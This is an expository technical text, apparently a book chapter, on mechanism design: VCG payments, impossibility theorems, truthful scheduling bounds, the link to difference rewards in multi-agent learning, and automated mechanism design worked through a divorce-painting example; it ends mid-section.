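Vickrey's idea extends well beyond auctions. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the total value of the outcome to all the agents, G = Σᵢ vᵢ(θᵢ, o). It asks for every agent's type and chooses the outcome o*(θ̂) with the highest total value according to the reports. Agent i cares only about its own value and its transfer, so the designer pays it the value that the outcome has for everyone else. The agent's reward then rises and falls with the total. The designer can also add any amount hᵢ that does not depend on agent i's report:

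tᵢ(θ̂) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o*(θ̂)) + hᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ).

These are the *Groves payments*. To see that they make honesty a dominant strategy, add the agent's own value to its transfer:

uᵢ = vᵢ(θᵢ, o*(θ̂)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o*(θ̂)) + hᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ).

Agent i cannot affect the last term. The other terms add up to the total value of the chosen outcome, using agent i's true type and the types the others reported. Agent i's report affects this total only by changing which outcome the mechanism chooses. If agent i reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximizes this total, so no false report can leave agent i better off.

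With hᵢ = 0, the payments would be very expensive. In the auction, each loser would receive 10, the value of the item to the winner, and the seller would hand out 20 to get rid of one item. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism avoids this by subtracting the best total the others could have had without agent i:

tᵢ(θ̂) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o*(θ̂)) − maxₒ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(θ̂ⱼ, o).

The transfer is never positive. *Mechanism Design* (Endriss, 2008) explains the amount an agent pays as the total loss its participation causes the others. In the auction, the others get a value of 0 when the bidder with a value of 10 takes part and 7 when it does not, so that bidder pays 7. The bidder with a value of 7 pays nothing, because the others get 10 whether or not it takes part.

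VCG is individually rational ex post if no outcome has a negative value for anyone, because adding an agent then cannot lower the best total. If some outcomes do have negative values, it may not be. Suppose a hedge between two neighbours would be worth 5 to one and −2 to the other. The mechanism plants the hedge and charges the first neighbour 2. The second pays nothing but is 2 worse off than without the hedge, because the first neighbour's payment does not go to the second as compensation.

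Nisan and Ronen use the same payments to buy a route through a network whose links belong to different owners. Each owner on the cheapest route receives the cost of the cheapest route that avoids its link, minus the cost of the other links on the cheapest route. Suppose the cheapest route has two links, costing 2 and 3, and the only alternative costs 9. The first owner receives 9 − 3 = 6 and the second receives 9 − 2 = 7. The buyer pays 13 in total, which is 8 more than the route costs to provide, in order to learn the true costs.

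The mechanism must also find the best outcome exactly, which may take too long in large auctions with many combinations of items. Nisan and Ronen warn that using a faster approximation instead usually destroys truthfulness, because the proof depends on an honest report leading to the highest total.

### What no rules can achieve

Groves payments require money, and they may not sum to zero. Three theorems show that a designer cannot, in general, avoid these problems.

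**Voting without payments.** Suppose a city asks its residents to rank three sites for a bridge. A resident whose favourite site has no chance may do better by ranking the second choice first. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* shows that no voting rule can remove this temptation except a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- At least three options can win, each of them under some set of ballots.
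- Voters may hold any ranking of the options.
- The rule involves no chance and no payments.
- Honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter.

With only two options, majority voting is truthful. A truthful rule can also exist if some rankings are impossible. For example, if residents live along a river and each wants the bridge as close to home as possible, the city can ask for their addresses and build at the median address.

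Nisan derives the theorem from an older one about group rankings. Suppose one voter changes its ballot and the winner changes from a to b. Under a truthful rule, the voter must have ranked a above b on the old ballot and b above a on the new one. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking matched one of the ballots could gain by submitting the other.

We can build a group ranking from any such rule. To compare a and b, we move them to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. The result depends only on how voters rank a against b, a ranks above b whenever every voter prefers it, and the comparisons never form a cycle. But Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, only a dictatorship produces group rankings with these properties. The voter who dictates the group ranking therefore also dictates the winner.

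Majority comparisons show why such rankings are hard to produce. If three voters rank the sites a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, the voters switch one by one from preferring b to preferring a. At some point one voter's switch reverses the group's ranking of a and b, and that voter also decides every other comparison.

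**Efficiency with a balanced budget.** Payments remove the obstacle that Gibbard and Satterthwaite found, but they create another. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents have quasilinear rewards and may place any values on the outcomes, no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and always have transfers that sum to exactly zero.

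The proof starts from another of their results, which is that under mild assumptions only Groves payments can satisfy the first two requirements. Return to the two neighbours, and let the hedge be worth anything from −1 to 1 to each of them. The best total is V(v₁, v₂), which equals v₁ + v₂ if that is positive and 0 if not. Adding up the two Groves payments gives

t₁ + t₂ = V(v₁, v₂) + h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁).

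If this is always zero, V must be the sum of a part that depends only on v₁ and a part that depends only on v₂. Then V(1, 1) + V(−1, −1) would equal V(1, −1) + V(−1, 1), since each side contains the same four parts. But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

Any money one neighbour pays has to go to the other. If the neighbour who dislikes the hedge receives that money, they have a reason to exaggerate their dislike. An auction avoids this problem because the payment can go to the seller, who reports nothing.

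A designer who accepts Bayesian truthfulness can balance the budget. The dAGVA mechanism, which Sandholm lists among the standard ones, pays each agent the expected benefit of its report to the others. The other agents fund this payment with amounts that do not depend on their own reports. However, some agents may expect to do better by not participating.

**Trade between one buyer and one seller.** In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that this problem is unavoidable even when one seller owns a single item and one buyer may want it. Each knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent draws from continuous distributions, each with positive density over its whole range, and the ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral and have quasilinear rewards. Under these conditions, no mechanism can at once be Bayesian incentive-compatible, individually rational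 ex interim, free of outside subsidy, and efficient, meaning that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. Under Groves payments, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's, so each trader gets the whole gain from the trade. That gain averages 2, including the cases where no trade takes place. The two traders together therefore expect 4, and someone else must supply the other 2 on average.

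No other efficient mechanism costs less. In any Bayesian truthful mechanism, a buyer's expected reward rises with its value at a rate equal to its probability of trading, and a seller's falls with its value at a rate equal to its own probability of trading. The trading rule therefore determines each trader's expected reward at every value, except for a constant. Under the Groves payments, a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 12 already earn nothing, so lowering the constant for either trader would make that type refuse to take part.

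Without a subsidy, the traders can do no better under these distributions than to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 3. This captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. If every possible buyer valued the item more than every possible seller did, a fixed price between the two ranges of values would capture all the gains without a subsidy.

All three theorems cover whole classes of settings, and a mechanism built for one particular case can sometimes escape them.

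### The cost of truthfulness in scheduling

Groves payments work because the designer's objective is the sum of the agents' values. When the designer has a different objective, requiring agents to be truthful can prevent the best outcome, even with unlimited money and computing time. In Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem, the designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible, but each machine is an agent trying to get the most pay for the least work. This problem is now the standard way to measure the loss from requiring truthfulness.

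Their mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time and pays that machine the second-shortest time, which makes the mechanism truthful. This is Vickrey's auction run separately for each task, and it can produce a slow schedule. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and one machine needs 60 minutes for each task while the others need 61. The fast machine wins all ten tasks and finishes after ten hours. If each machine took one task, everything would be done in 61 minutes. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, gives the general version, with n tasks that take 1 unit of time on one machine and 1 + ε on the others. The mechanism takes n/(1 + ε) times as long as the best schedule, and this ratio approaches n as ε shrinks.

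The mechanism never takes more than n times the optimal finishing time, because it minimises total work. In the best schedule, each of the n machines works for at most the optimal finishing time, so the total work is at most n times that. The mechanism's total is no higher, even if one machine does all the work.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee anything better. If so, incentives would cause the whole loss. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) points out that a designer who knew the true times could find the best schedule, or one at most twice as long if the calculation had to be fast.

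Truthfulness limits the schedule because of how a machine's tasks can change with its report. Suppose a machine with times t receives the tasks marked by a, where aⱼ is 1 if it gets task j and 0 if not. With times t′ and the other reports unchanged, it receives a′. A machine with times t must not gain by reporting t′, and one with times t′ must not gain by reporting t. Adding these two conditions cancels the payments and leaves

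Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)(t′ⱼ − tⱼ) ≤ 0.

This property is called *weak monotonicity*. If a machine becomes faster at every task it already has and slower at every other task, its allocation cannot change.

An example with two machines and four tasks shows how weak monotonicity can make a schedule take about twice as long as necessary. Suppose each task takes either machine one hour, and the mechanism gives each machine two tasks. Now suppose machine A's time falls to almost zero on each of its own tasks and rises to just over an hour on each of machine B's. By weak monotonicity, A keeps the same tasks, so B still works for two hours while A has almost no work. If A took over one of B's tasks, both would finish in about an hour. Uneven splits lead to the same loss after a few more steps, which gives Nisan and Ronen's lower bound of 2.

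Researchers slowly raised this bound to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3. The 2020 paper then raised it to 1 + √(n − 1), the first bound that grew with the number of machines. For 100 machines this is about 11, far from 100. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved that the best possible ratio is n.

The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. If everything else stays fixed, one of the two gets the task when its reported time is below a threshold that depends on the other machine's time, z. When the fastest machine always wins, the threshold is z. Lowering the threshold for one machine raises it for the other. If a designer tried to spread the work by setting the first machine's threshold at z/2, so that it gave up the task sooner, the second machine would keep the task until its time was twice the first machine's.

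Christodoulou and colleagues average over all pairs of machines and a range of values for z to show that at least one machine, which they call the root, must have thresholds that add up to about (n − 1)z or more on the tasks it shares with the n − 1 others. If the root's time on each shared task is just below its threshold and it receives all of these tasks, it works for about (n − 1)z, although the other machines could have done one task each in time z. Adding a task of length z that only the root can do brings the root's total to about nz and leaves the best finishing time at z.

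Most of the proof shows that the root receives all these tasks at once. This is difficult because the threshold for one task may shift when the root's times for other tasks change. Christodoulou and colleagues solve this problem by placing a very large number of similar tasks between each pair of machines and proving that some selection of them behaves as required.

The result holds however much computing time the mechanism has, but it covers only the worst case for deterministic mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy. It also requires that a machine can be fast at one task and slow at another. If machines differ only in overall speed, each has a single private number, and a truthful mechanism can find the best schedule. Christodoulou and colleagues describe a truthful mechanism by Lavi and Swamy that achieves a ratio of 2 when every task time is either "low" or "high".

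Randomisation improves the guarantee by a factor of only about two. In November 2026, three preprints gave the same lower bound of (n + 1)/2 times the optimum, where n is the number of machines, for mechanisms in which honesty maximises each machine's expected reward. One is by Li (2026), another is *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026), and the third is *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026). AI models helped to develop the proof in the third. Li also gives a mechanism that reaches this bound exactly for seven or more machines. With 100 machines, the guarantee improves from 100 times the optimum to 50.5 times.

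The bound comes from a similar arrangement of tasks. The root has one task that only it can do and shares one task with each other machine, and every task takes 1 hour. A mechanism that treats machines alike and considers each shared task separately assigns it to either machine with probability ½. The root's expected work is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours, while the best schedule takes 1 hour. A mechanism could in principle consider all the tasks together to avoid overloading the root. The difficult part of the proofs is showing that truthfulness prevents it from doing this well.

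Anastasiadis and colleagues describe a mechanism that comes close to the bound and remains truthful even for a machine that knows how the random draws will turn out. For each task, it considers only machines that report at most twice the shortest time and picks one at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the squares of their times. In the example with ten machines, the fast one would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting each task, instead of always getting it.

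More information can also help the designer. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a mechanism by Daskalakis and Weinberg that uses a prior over the machines' times. Its schedule takes at most twice as long as that of the best truthful mechanism, which may itself take much longer than the best possible schedule. Nisan and Ronen gave a mechanism that finds the best schedule if the designer can observe how long each machine took before paying it, but it may need exponential computing time.

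## How are truthful payments related to learnable rewards?

Groves payments make honesty an agent's best choice, and difference rewards help an agent learn what its own actions contribute. The two come from separate fields but have the same form. Let V(θ) be the total value of the best outcome when the agents' types are θ. If every agent reports honestly, agent i's reward in a Groves mechanism is

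uᵢ = V(θ) + hᵢ(θ₋ᵢ),

and the usual factored reward in a collective is

gᵢ = G(z) − Γ(z₋ᵢ).

With both truthful payments and learnable rewards, the agent receives the system objective plus or minus an amount that it cannot affect. Parkes pointed this out in 2004 and suggested that a mechanism designer could choose the free term hᵢ to make the reward easier to learn from, just as the designer of a collective chooses Γ.

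### The same subtraction in an auction

In the example of the three bidders who value an item at 10, 7 and 3, G is the item's value to whoever gets it. The table compares each bidder's difference reward with what it earns under VCG.

| Bidder's value | G with the bidder | G without the bidder | Difference reward | VCG reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
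| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without the first bidder, the item goes to the bidder who values it at 7. The match depends on this reallocation. If the item stayed unsold, G would fall to 0 and the first bidder's difference reward would be 10, the same as if it got the item free, so it would have a reason to exaggerate its value.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items. One bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The best total is 11, with A and B going to the first two bidders. Without the first bidder, the best total is 9, with the pair going to the third. The first bidder therefore keeps 11 − 9 = 2 of its value of 6 and pays 4. If removing the first bidder instead left B with the second bidder and A unassigned, the total would be 5. The first bidder's difference reward would then be 11 − 5 = 6, the full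 value of its item, and it would pay nothing.

Clamping, as used in collectives, changes one agent's action and holds the others' actions fixed. The items can still be reallocated, because the actions in these auctions are reports, and the mechanism computes a new outcome from the other bidders' unchanged reports. Parkes states the match for the case where agents only report their types, G is the sum of their values, and clamping an agent means removing it.

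The subtraction also works when the mechanism makes a series of decisions. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) gives each agent the value of the best plan for everyone, minus the value the others would get from the plan best for them. An agent's report can change the first plan but not the second, so honesty is again the best choice.

### Where the match breaks

The designer of a collective can compute G, but a mechanism designer doesn't know the agents' types and has to rely on their reports. An agent's total reward in a Groves mechanism is therefore its own true value plus the values the others reported, which equals G only if the others are honest.

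Suppose the bidder with a value of 7 reports 12. If the bidder with a value of 10 reports honestly, it loses and earns 0, and G is 7. If it reports 13, it wins and pays 12, so its reward falls to −2 while G rises to 10. The reward is therefore not factored. Parkes notes that the agents can still move towards honesty, because an honest report is the best response whatever the others report. Once the others are honest, the reward is factored.

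The two settings also differ in whether agents can refuse to take part. A bidder who expects to lose money will stay away, so individual rationality limits the choice of hᵢ. Nothing similar limits Γ, because a robot will keep working no matter how much a programmer subtracts from its reward.

Transfers also have to be funded. In Garrido-Merchán's example, three agents together produce 14, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, a total of 15. Their work is complementary, so each gets credit for some of the same gains. The extra 1 doesn't matter if the rewards are only used to train robots, but a designer who paid three contractors these amounts out of the 14 they produced would be 1 short. In the auction, the difference rewards add up to only 3, and the seller keeps the other 7.

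In other respects a mechanism needs less than a collective does. Factoredness requires an agent's reward to follow G whatever the other agents do, whereas a mechanism only has to produce a good outcome in equilibrium. Parkes gives an example with two agents, in which one agent's reward equals G near the best outcome and −G elsewhere. The best outcome is still stable because neither agent gains by leaving it. But a learner that starts far from it may move further away, so a designer of learning agents has reason to want factoredness.

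Repetition also weakens the match. An agent's report in one round can influence what the others learn and then report in later rounds. Those reports determine the agent's later free terms, so an agent that plans ahead could affect amounts that were supposed to be beyond its control. The general theory of collectives handles this by excluding from Γ everything the agent may have affected in earlier rounds. Parkes's proposal treats each round as a separate game, which is reasonable for simple learners that look only at their latest reward.

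### Choosing payments for agents that learn

Among the Groves mechanisms that agents would join voluntarily, VCG raises the most revenue, which is why economists usually choose it. Parkes looked instead for payments that would help simple learners find the honest report sooner. In Wolpert and Tumer's bar problem, clamping an agent to its average action had worked well. Parkes's *VCG-WLU mechanism*, which takes the second half of its name from the wonderful life utility, replaces the agent's report with its average type θ̄ᵢ:

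hᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ) = −V(θ̄ᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ).

When all agents report honestly, an agent's reward is V(θ) − V(θ̄ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), the best total for its actual type minus the best total if its type were average. The designer takes the average type from its prior, so the agent's report doesn't affect the subtracted term, and honesty remains a dominant strategy.

Suppose the mechanism sells one item to bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average type is 0.5. Let b be the highest report among a bidder's rivals. If the bidder had the average type, the best total would be max(0.5, b). The mechanism subtracts this from the value that the rivals receive:

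- The winner's rivals receive nothing, so its transfer is −max(0.5, b).
- A loser's rivals receive b, so its transfer is b − max(0.5, b). This is 0 if b is at least 0.5, and b − 0.5 if not.

The winner therefore pays the second-highest report or 0.5, whichever is higher. If every report is below 0.5, the losers pay too.

When the two bidders value the item at 0.4 and 0.3, the first wins and pays 0.5, so its reward is −0.1. The second pays 0.1 and gets nothing, so its reward is also −0.1. The seller collects 0.6 for an item that neither bidder values above 0.4. Either bidder would do worse by lying. If the first reported 0.2, it would lose the item and pay 0.2. If the second reported 0.45, it would win and pay 0.5 for an item worth 0.3 to it.

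The winner pays the same price as in an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. According to Garrido-Merchán, Myerson showed in 1981 that this reserve maximises the seller's revenue when values are distributed this way. But in the ordinary auction, bidders with values below 0.5 can decline to buy, and losers never pay.

A bidder who already knows that its value is below 0.5 cannot gain from the VCG-WLU auction. It earns 0 if a rival reports at least 0.5 and loses money otherwise. The auction is therefore not individually rational ex interim or ex post. Parkes shows that it is individually rational ex ante. When b is below 0.5, the average of max(v, b) over the bidder's possible values v is

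b² + (1 − b²)/2 = ½ + b²/2,

which is never less than the 0.5 that the mechanism subtracts. When b is 0.5 or more, the mechanism subtracts b, and max(v, b) is at least b. A bidder would therefore join if it had to commit itself before learning its value. It would still prefer VCG, since with three honest bidders it can expect 1/12 per round under VCG and only 1/24 under VCG-WLU.

Other designers have used the free term to give money back to the agents. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) describes every Groves mechanism as VCG followed by a redistribution in which each agent's share depends only on the others' reports. For example, the seller in the 10-7-3 auction could give each bidder a third of the second-highest report among its rivals. The bidders would get back 1, 1 and 2.33 of the 7 that the winner paid, and honesty would still be a dominant strategy. VCG-WLU takes more money from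 the bidders, so a designer who wants both low charges and easy learning has to compromise.

### Parkes's experiments

Parkes used simulations to compare VCG-WLU with ordinary VCG and with a team rule, the Groves mechanism in which hᵢ is zero. Each agent reported its true type times one of six multipliers from 0.6 to 1.1, where 1 is honest. The agent kept an estimate Q(k) of the reward from each multiplier k and updated only the estimate for the multiplier it had just used. It chose k with probability proportional to e^(Q(k)/T), a method called Boltzmann learning. The temperature T fell over time, so the agent experimented less.

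In the auctions, the bidders had values between 0 and 1. In the congestion games, the mechanism decided who should go to a bar on a single night. A player of type θ who attended with a crowd of x people got a value of x × e^(−x/θ), which is highest when x equals θ. A player who stayed at home got 0.

| Game | Agents | Random rounds | Learning rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 40 |
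| Auction | 3 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Congestion, types 1 to 6 | 8 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Congestion, types 1 to 3 | 4 | 100 | 500 | 60 |

Parkes measured the multipliers' average distance from 1 and the share of the best possible total value that the agents achieved. The team rule came last in all four games. VCG-WLU did slightly better than VCG in the early rounds of the five-bidder auction and clearly better in the three-bidder auction. It also beat VCG in both congestion games.

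The number of bidders matters because the winner's payment differs between VCG and VCG-WLU only when the second-highest report is below 0.5. When bidders are honest, this happens in half of rounds with three bidders but only 19 per cent of rounds with five.

The ranking also agrees with a calculation of the noise in the rewards. All three rules give the same expected gain from switching to a better multiplier, but they differ in how much the reward varies from round to round. The table assumes that bidders get new values each round and report honestly. Its last column estimates how many rounds a bidder in a three-bidder auction needs to tell a multiplier of 0.6 from 1. As in the earlier example with 100 agents, the bidder tries each option half the time until the expected gap is twice the standard error.

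| Payment rule | Standard deviation of reward, 3 bidders | Standard deviation of reward, 5 bidders | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.19 | 0.14 | about 700 |
| VCG | 0.16 | 0.09 | about 490 |
| VCG-WLU | 0.13 | 0.08 | about 340 |

Telling 0.9 from 1 is much harder, because reporting 0.9 lowers a bidder's reward by only about 0.002 per round. By the same test, distinguishing them would take over 50,000 rounds even under VCG-WLU, and the learners in the three-bidder auction had 1,000. They had time to learn to avoid very low bids, but not to identify the honest bid reliably.

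These experiments are weak evidence for using VCG-WLU in practice. Parkes tuned the initial learning rate and the fall in temperature separately for each payment rule. This compares the rules at their best, but a designer who cannot set the agents' rewards usually cannot set their learning rates either. The games were small, and the results appear only as curves. The efficiency graphs run from 0.95 or 0.96 to 1, so the differences in value were a few percentage points at most. High efficiency is also easy to achieve in an auction, since the bidder with the highest value still wins if everyone bids 0.7 of their value. The agents could not leave, so the experiments did not test whether bidders would stay despite the losses that VCG-WLU sometimes imposes.

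### Is reward design a mechanism with one agent?

In a 2026 preprint monograph, Garrido-Merchán makes a stronger claim than Parkes did. The monograph presents reward design as mechanism design with one agent and states that "the inversion is exact". The designer writes a reward function, and the agent's best policy is the resulting behaviour.

One version of this is true. Suppose the designer knows the agent's type θ and wants it to pursue some other reward w(o). It can offer the transfer

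t(o) = w(o) − v(θ, o),

and the agent's total reward becomes w(o). The designer has replaced the agent's reward without touching its preferences. But this requires a designer who knows the type and has enough money, and an agent who values money as the quasilinear formula assumes and cannot refuse the deal.

If the type is private and the agent can refuse, the claim fails even with one agent. For example, suppose a seller faces one buyer, whose value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller could set the buyer's reward, it could make the buyer want to pay the item's full value, which averages 0.5. If the seller can only set the rules, the best it can do is charge a fixed price of 0.5, which the buyer accepts half the time, so the average revenue is 0.25.

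Garrido-Merchán also equates *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend, with a failure of incentive compatibility. In both cases, the agent exploits the rules. But a programmer who writes a robot's reward knows exactly what the robot is maximising, even if it is the wrong goal, whereas an auctioneer may know exactly what outcome they want without knowing the bidders' values.

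The monograph is more convincing when it describes the VCG payment as a *counterfactual baseline*, a reinforcement learning term for an amount subtracted from a reward to isolate what the agent's own action added. COMA, a method for training teams of agents, subtracts such a baseline to reduce noise, whereas VCG subtracts one to make honesty the best choice.

Garrido-Merchán classes this correspondence as an exact reduction, meaning that a theorem translates one problem into the other while preserving its values and solutions. But the theorem on difference rewards assumes that all agents share one payoff. In a VCG mechanism, the agents' rewards follow a common total only after the payments, and that total is the true G only if the others report honestly. In the same monograph, Garrido-Merchán warns against stating such correspondences without their conditions. The subtraction is the same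 under the conditions that Parkes gives, but without them the correspondence is only what the monograph calls a structural analogy.

### Learners that never find the honest bid

Parkes hoped to speed up a process that would eventually lead to honesty, but later work has found simple learners that don't become honest. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) treats whether learners become honest as a separate property to test, called *truthful convergence*, because learners keep experimenting and cannot be expected to follow an equilibrium from the start.

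In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied two people who each tell a program their value and let it bid for them in a long series of second-price auctions. The programs use *multiplicative weights*, a method that makes a bid more likely the more it would have earned in past auctions. When the values are 1 and 0.5, the first program's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the second's are spread between 0 and 0.5. The first program wins practically every auction at an average price of about 0.27, instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both bid honestly.

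The programs stop before they reach truthful bids because no difference in reward moves them further. Once the second program never bids above 0.5, the first earns the same from every bid above 0.5. The second loses with every bid in its range, so those bids all earn 0.

The low prices give people a reason to lie to their own programs. Someone with a value of 0.4 who faces a rival with a value of 0.5 always loses if they are honest. If they tell the program that the item is worth 1, they win at an average price of 0.27 and gain about 0.13 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse in first-price auctions, even though these are not truthful for ordinary bidders. Once learning settled down, the winning program paid about the second-highest value, so users had no reason to misreport to it.

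VCG-WLU payments would make no difference to programs like these. In any given round, the free term adds the same amount to the reward of every possible bid, so it cancels when the program compares them. Parkes's learners compare rewards from different rounds, and for them a better free term reduces the noise. No free term can separate two bids that earn the same, though more experimentation can. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work in which all the programs first bid at random for a long time and then reached their dominant strategies. Rivals that bid at random will sometimes bid just below a program's value, and a program that has bid too low will then miss a profitable win.

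A program can also go wrong because its information is out of date. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied programs that update only their estimate for the action they have just taken, as Parkes's learners do. In a prisoner's dilemma, competing is a dominant strategy, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both compete. While two programs are cooperating, each learns that cooperation brings a high reward. When one tries competing and gains from it, the other soon does the same, and both learn that competing now brings a low reward. They rarely try cooperation while competing, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when the other program was cooperating, and both go back to it. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, although the programs experiment independently and neither intends to collude.

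Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the problem disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. A designer can make this possible by giving the agents enough feedback. In a second-price auction, for example, the seller could announce the highest rival bid after each round, so a program could work out what any other bid would have earned. This remedy changes only what agents learn, not the payments. It would not have helped Kolumbus and Nisan's programs, which already took into account what every bid would have earned.

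Learning agents may also pay each other to bid low, like the two bidders in the earlier example who shared the 4 they saved. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that when the two highest values differ, the second-price auction is not stable against such payments, whatever regret-minimising method the agents use. It also finds that the seller's revenue may fall to zero.

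## Can a computer design the rules for a single case?

A designer with a single dispute to settle may need a mechanism only for that case, not for a whole class of preferences. In Conitzer and Sandholm's automated approach, a computer searches for the best truthful mechanism for the case. By the revelation principle, an untruthful mechanism could not do better.

The designer supplies the outcomes, agents, types, prior and objective, along with the reward that each type gets from each outcome. The designer also states whether the mechanism may use payments and lotteries, and which senses of truthfulness and individual rationality it must satisfy. Since payments are optional, the method also covers elections and barter markets, where VCG is not useful. The lists of outcomes and types must be finite, so the designer must replace any continuous range of values with a grid.

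### A painting and a divorce

Sandholm gives the example of a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is either a "low" type, who cares little about the painting, or a "high" type, who is strongly attached to it.

| Type | Gets the painting | Other spouse gets it | Joint ownership | Burned |
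|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| High | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

Each spouse is low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2. The arbitrator wants the highest total reward and cannot use payments.

An arbitrator who knew the types would give the painting to whoever cared more. Both spouses are low with probability 0.64, exactly one is high with probability 0.32, and both are high with probability 0.04, so the expected total would be

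0.64 × 2 + 0.32 × 100 + 0.04 × 100 = 37.28.

But the arbitrator has to ask the spouses how much they care, and even a spouse who cares little wants the painting. If claiming to be high were enough to get it, both would claim to be high.

### The linear program

Let p(o | θ) be the probability that the mechanism chooses outcome o when the agents report the types θ. The unknowns are these probabilities and, if the designer allows payments, the transfers tᵢ(θ). The divorce has four possible pairs of reports and four outcomes, so there are 16 probabilities to find.

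If agent i has type θᵢ, reports θ̂ᵢ and faces the reports θ₋ᵢ, its expected reward is

Uᵢ(θ̂ᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = Σₒ p(o | θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) vᵢ(θᵢ, o) + tᵢ(θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

With γ(θ) as the prior, the computer chooses the unknowns to maximise

Σ_θ γ(θ) Σₒ p(o | θ) G(θ, o).

The probabilities for each set of reports must be valid:

p(o | θ) ≥ 0 and Σₒ p(o | θ) = 1.

For honesty to be a dominant strategy, the following must hold for every agent, every true type, every false report and all reports by the others:

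Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(θ̂ᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

If the designer needs only Bayesian truthfulness, the inequality applies to averages over the other agents' types:

Σ_θ₋ᵢ γ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ_θ₋ᵢ γ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) Uᵢ(θ̂ᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

Finally, if agents can refuse to take part, the designer adds one of these conditions:

- Ex post: Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every combination of types.
- Ex interim: Σ_θ₋ᵢ γ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every type of every agent.

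A seller who wants revenue replaces the objective with −Σ_θ γ(θ) Σᵢ tᵢ(θ). The seller still needs to learn the bidders' types because no bidder will pay more than the goods are worth to them, as Conitzer and Sandholm explain in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*.

The prior and the rewards are known numbers, so every line of the program is a sum of the unknowns, each multiplied by a constant. Standard software can therefore solve it. To rule out lotteries, the designer requires every probability to be 0 or 1, which turns the problem into a *mixed integer program*.

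### The three computed mechanisms

Sandholm's system found a different mechanism for each version of the problem.

| Husband's and wife's reports | Dominant strategies, no lotteries | Bayesian, no lotteries | Bayesian, lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Husband | Joint ownership | Husband 25/44, wife 19/44 |
| High, low | Husband | Husband | Husband |
| Low, high | Husband | Wife | Wife |
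| High, high | Husband | Burn | Burn 5/11, husband 6/11 |
| Expected total reward | 21.6 | 32.48 | 35.10 |

Sandholm gives the lottery probabilities as 0.57, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.55. With exactly those figures, a low spouse of either sex would gain slightly by claiming to be high. The fractions in the table round to the same figures and satisfy every constraint.

The first mechanism ignores the reports, so nobody can gain by lying. The husband's reward averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6, and the wife gets nothing. Permanent joint ownership would give the same total and divide it equally, but the arbitrator's objective did not include fairness.

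The second mechanism gives the painting to a spouse who is the only one to report high. A low spouse may be tempted to claim to be high, but risks the painting being burned if the other spouse also reports high. The expected total is

0.64 × 2 + 0.32 × 100 + 0.04 × (−20) = 32.48.

The third mechanism burns the painting less often. When both report high, the total is −20 with probability 5/11 and 100 with probability 6/11, an average of 45.45. The expected total is therefore 1.28 + 32 + 0.04 × 45.45 = 35.10.

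The next table checks the Bayesian truthfulness constraints. Each figure is a spouse's expected reward, assuming that the other spouse is honest.

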